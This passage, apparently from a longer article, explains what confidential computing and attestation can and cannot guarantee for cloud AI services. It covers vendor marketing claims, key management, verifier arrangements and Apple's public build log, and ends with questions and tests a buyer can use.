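Attestation identifies only the platform and the code that started on it. Code with a serious flaw will pass every time unless the customer's policy rejects its measurement. NVIDIA's statement that checking evidence and releasing keys "replace direct platform trust" could wrongly suggest that an attested system is safe.

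According to Unmitigated Risk, every major cloud company uses wording like "even the infrastructure provider cannot access your data" on its product pages. A more accurate claim would be that the provider's ordinary administrative software cannot read the TEE's memory. The provider may still learn some of the data through side channels or by opening the server.

Some cloud companies sell managed "confidential services", such as databases that supposedly run in TEEs. ANSSI says that the provider still controls these services, although the name suggests it has no access. It adds that many customers share each service and that users can never meaningfully attest it. "Never" may be too strong for AI services that publish their software's measurements, but customers who receive no measurements to check have to trust the provider.

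With "bring your own key", the provider still holds the key, although the name suggests that the cloud is shut out. ANSSI suggests that an independent hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, could check a VM's attestation itself before releasing a key, but as of October 2025 the agency knew of no product that did this. A spokesperson for Germany's BSI told The Register that confidential computing does not remove dependence on other services, such as key management.

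Cohere promises to protect the whole request on both the processor and the GPU. A GPU's confidential mode covers only part of this, because the prompt also passes through a tokenizer on the main processor and possibly through logs, databases and an agent's tools. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* describes tests of Google Cloud machines that combined Intel TDX with H100 GPUs. The tests used separate verification services from Intel and NVIDIA.

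ANSSI describes the aim of confidential computing as having remote code "compute the expected result" despite a hostile host. For a language model, the expected result is whatever the model would normally produce, including false statements. Isolation prevents the host from directly changing the calculation, but it does not make the answer true. Nor does it protect the answer outside the TEE, where anyone with access to the user's screen, chat history or email can read it.

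### What users can check and what they delegate

Most users will never see an attestation report. Their app checks it or relies on another party to do so. *TLS and TEEs*, by the developers of Cocos AI, describes two arrangements. In the "passport" model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier and passes the result to the user. In the "background-check" model, the user's side receives the evidence and has a verifier check it. If the provider runs the verifier in either model, the user has to trust the provider's own claim about its server.

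The verifier also needs reference values for genuine software. Unmitigated Risk says these largely do not exist for the many combinations of firmware, bootloader and kernel in use. It cites an IDC survey in which 84% of IT leaders called validating attestation their top obstacle to adoption.

A public log can solve part of this problem. Unmitigated Risk reports that Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute service in one. Users' devices send data only to servers whose measurements appear in the log, and Apple provides a virtual environment in which researchers can examine the software. To spy on one user with a special build, Apple would have to publish that build where researchers could find it.

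The log does not prevent Apple from publishing a bad build, so somebody has to examine the entries. It also works only if everyone sees the same log and the user's device performs the check.

| Question | Who can check |
|---|---|
| Did a certified key sign the report? | The user's app |
| Is the measurement in the public log? | The user's app |
| Does everyone see the same log? | Independent groups that compare copies |
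| Does the measurement match the published source? | Anyone who can reproduce the build |
| Does the code store or leak prompts? | Expert reviewers |
| Who can open the server? | An auditor who visits the data centre |

### What a buyer should ask for

A company buying a confidential AI service can ask for more than a certificate or a diagram. The provider should disclose:

- a sample attestation report, with reference values for the firmware, the operating system and the AI software
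- the exact contents of the report data, and whether they depend on the connection's shared secret
- where the virtual TPM runs, who owns the secret from which it derives its permanent key, and who certifies that key, as Sardar (2025) asks about Microsoft's Azure
- who checks the GPU's report, and what happens if that check fails
- every service outside the TEE that handles prompts, answers or keys in plaintext
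- who can change the key-release policy, and who owns and guards the machines

The buyer can then test some of these answers by checking whether the client software rejects evidence from an altered image, evidence showing outdated firmware, a genuine report from a different connection, and a report with empty report data. If the client accepts any of them, the provider's claim fails, however good the hardware is. These tests don't cover the data centre's physical security, so the buyer also needs a recent report from an auditor who inspected the building and its access records.
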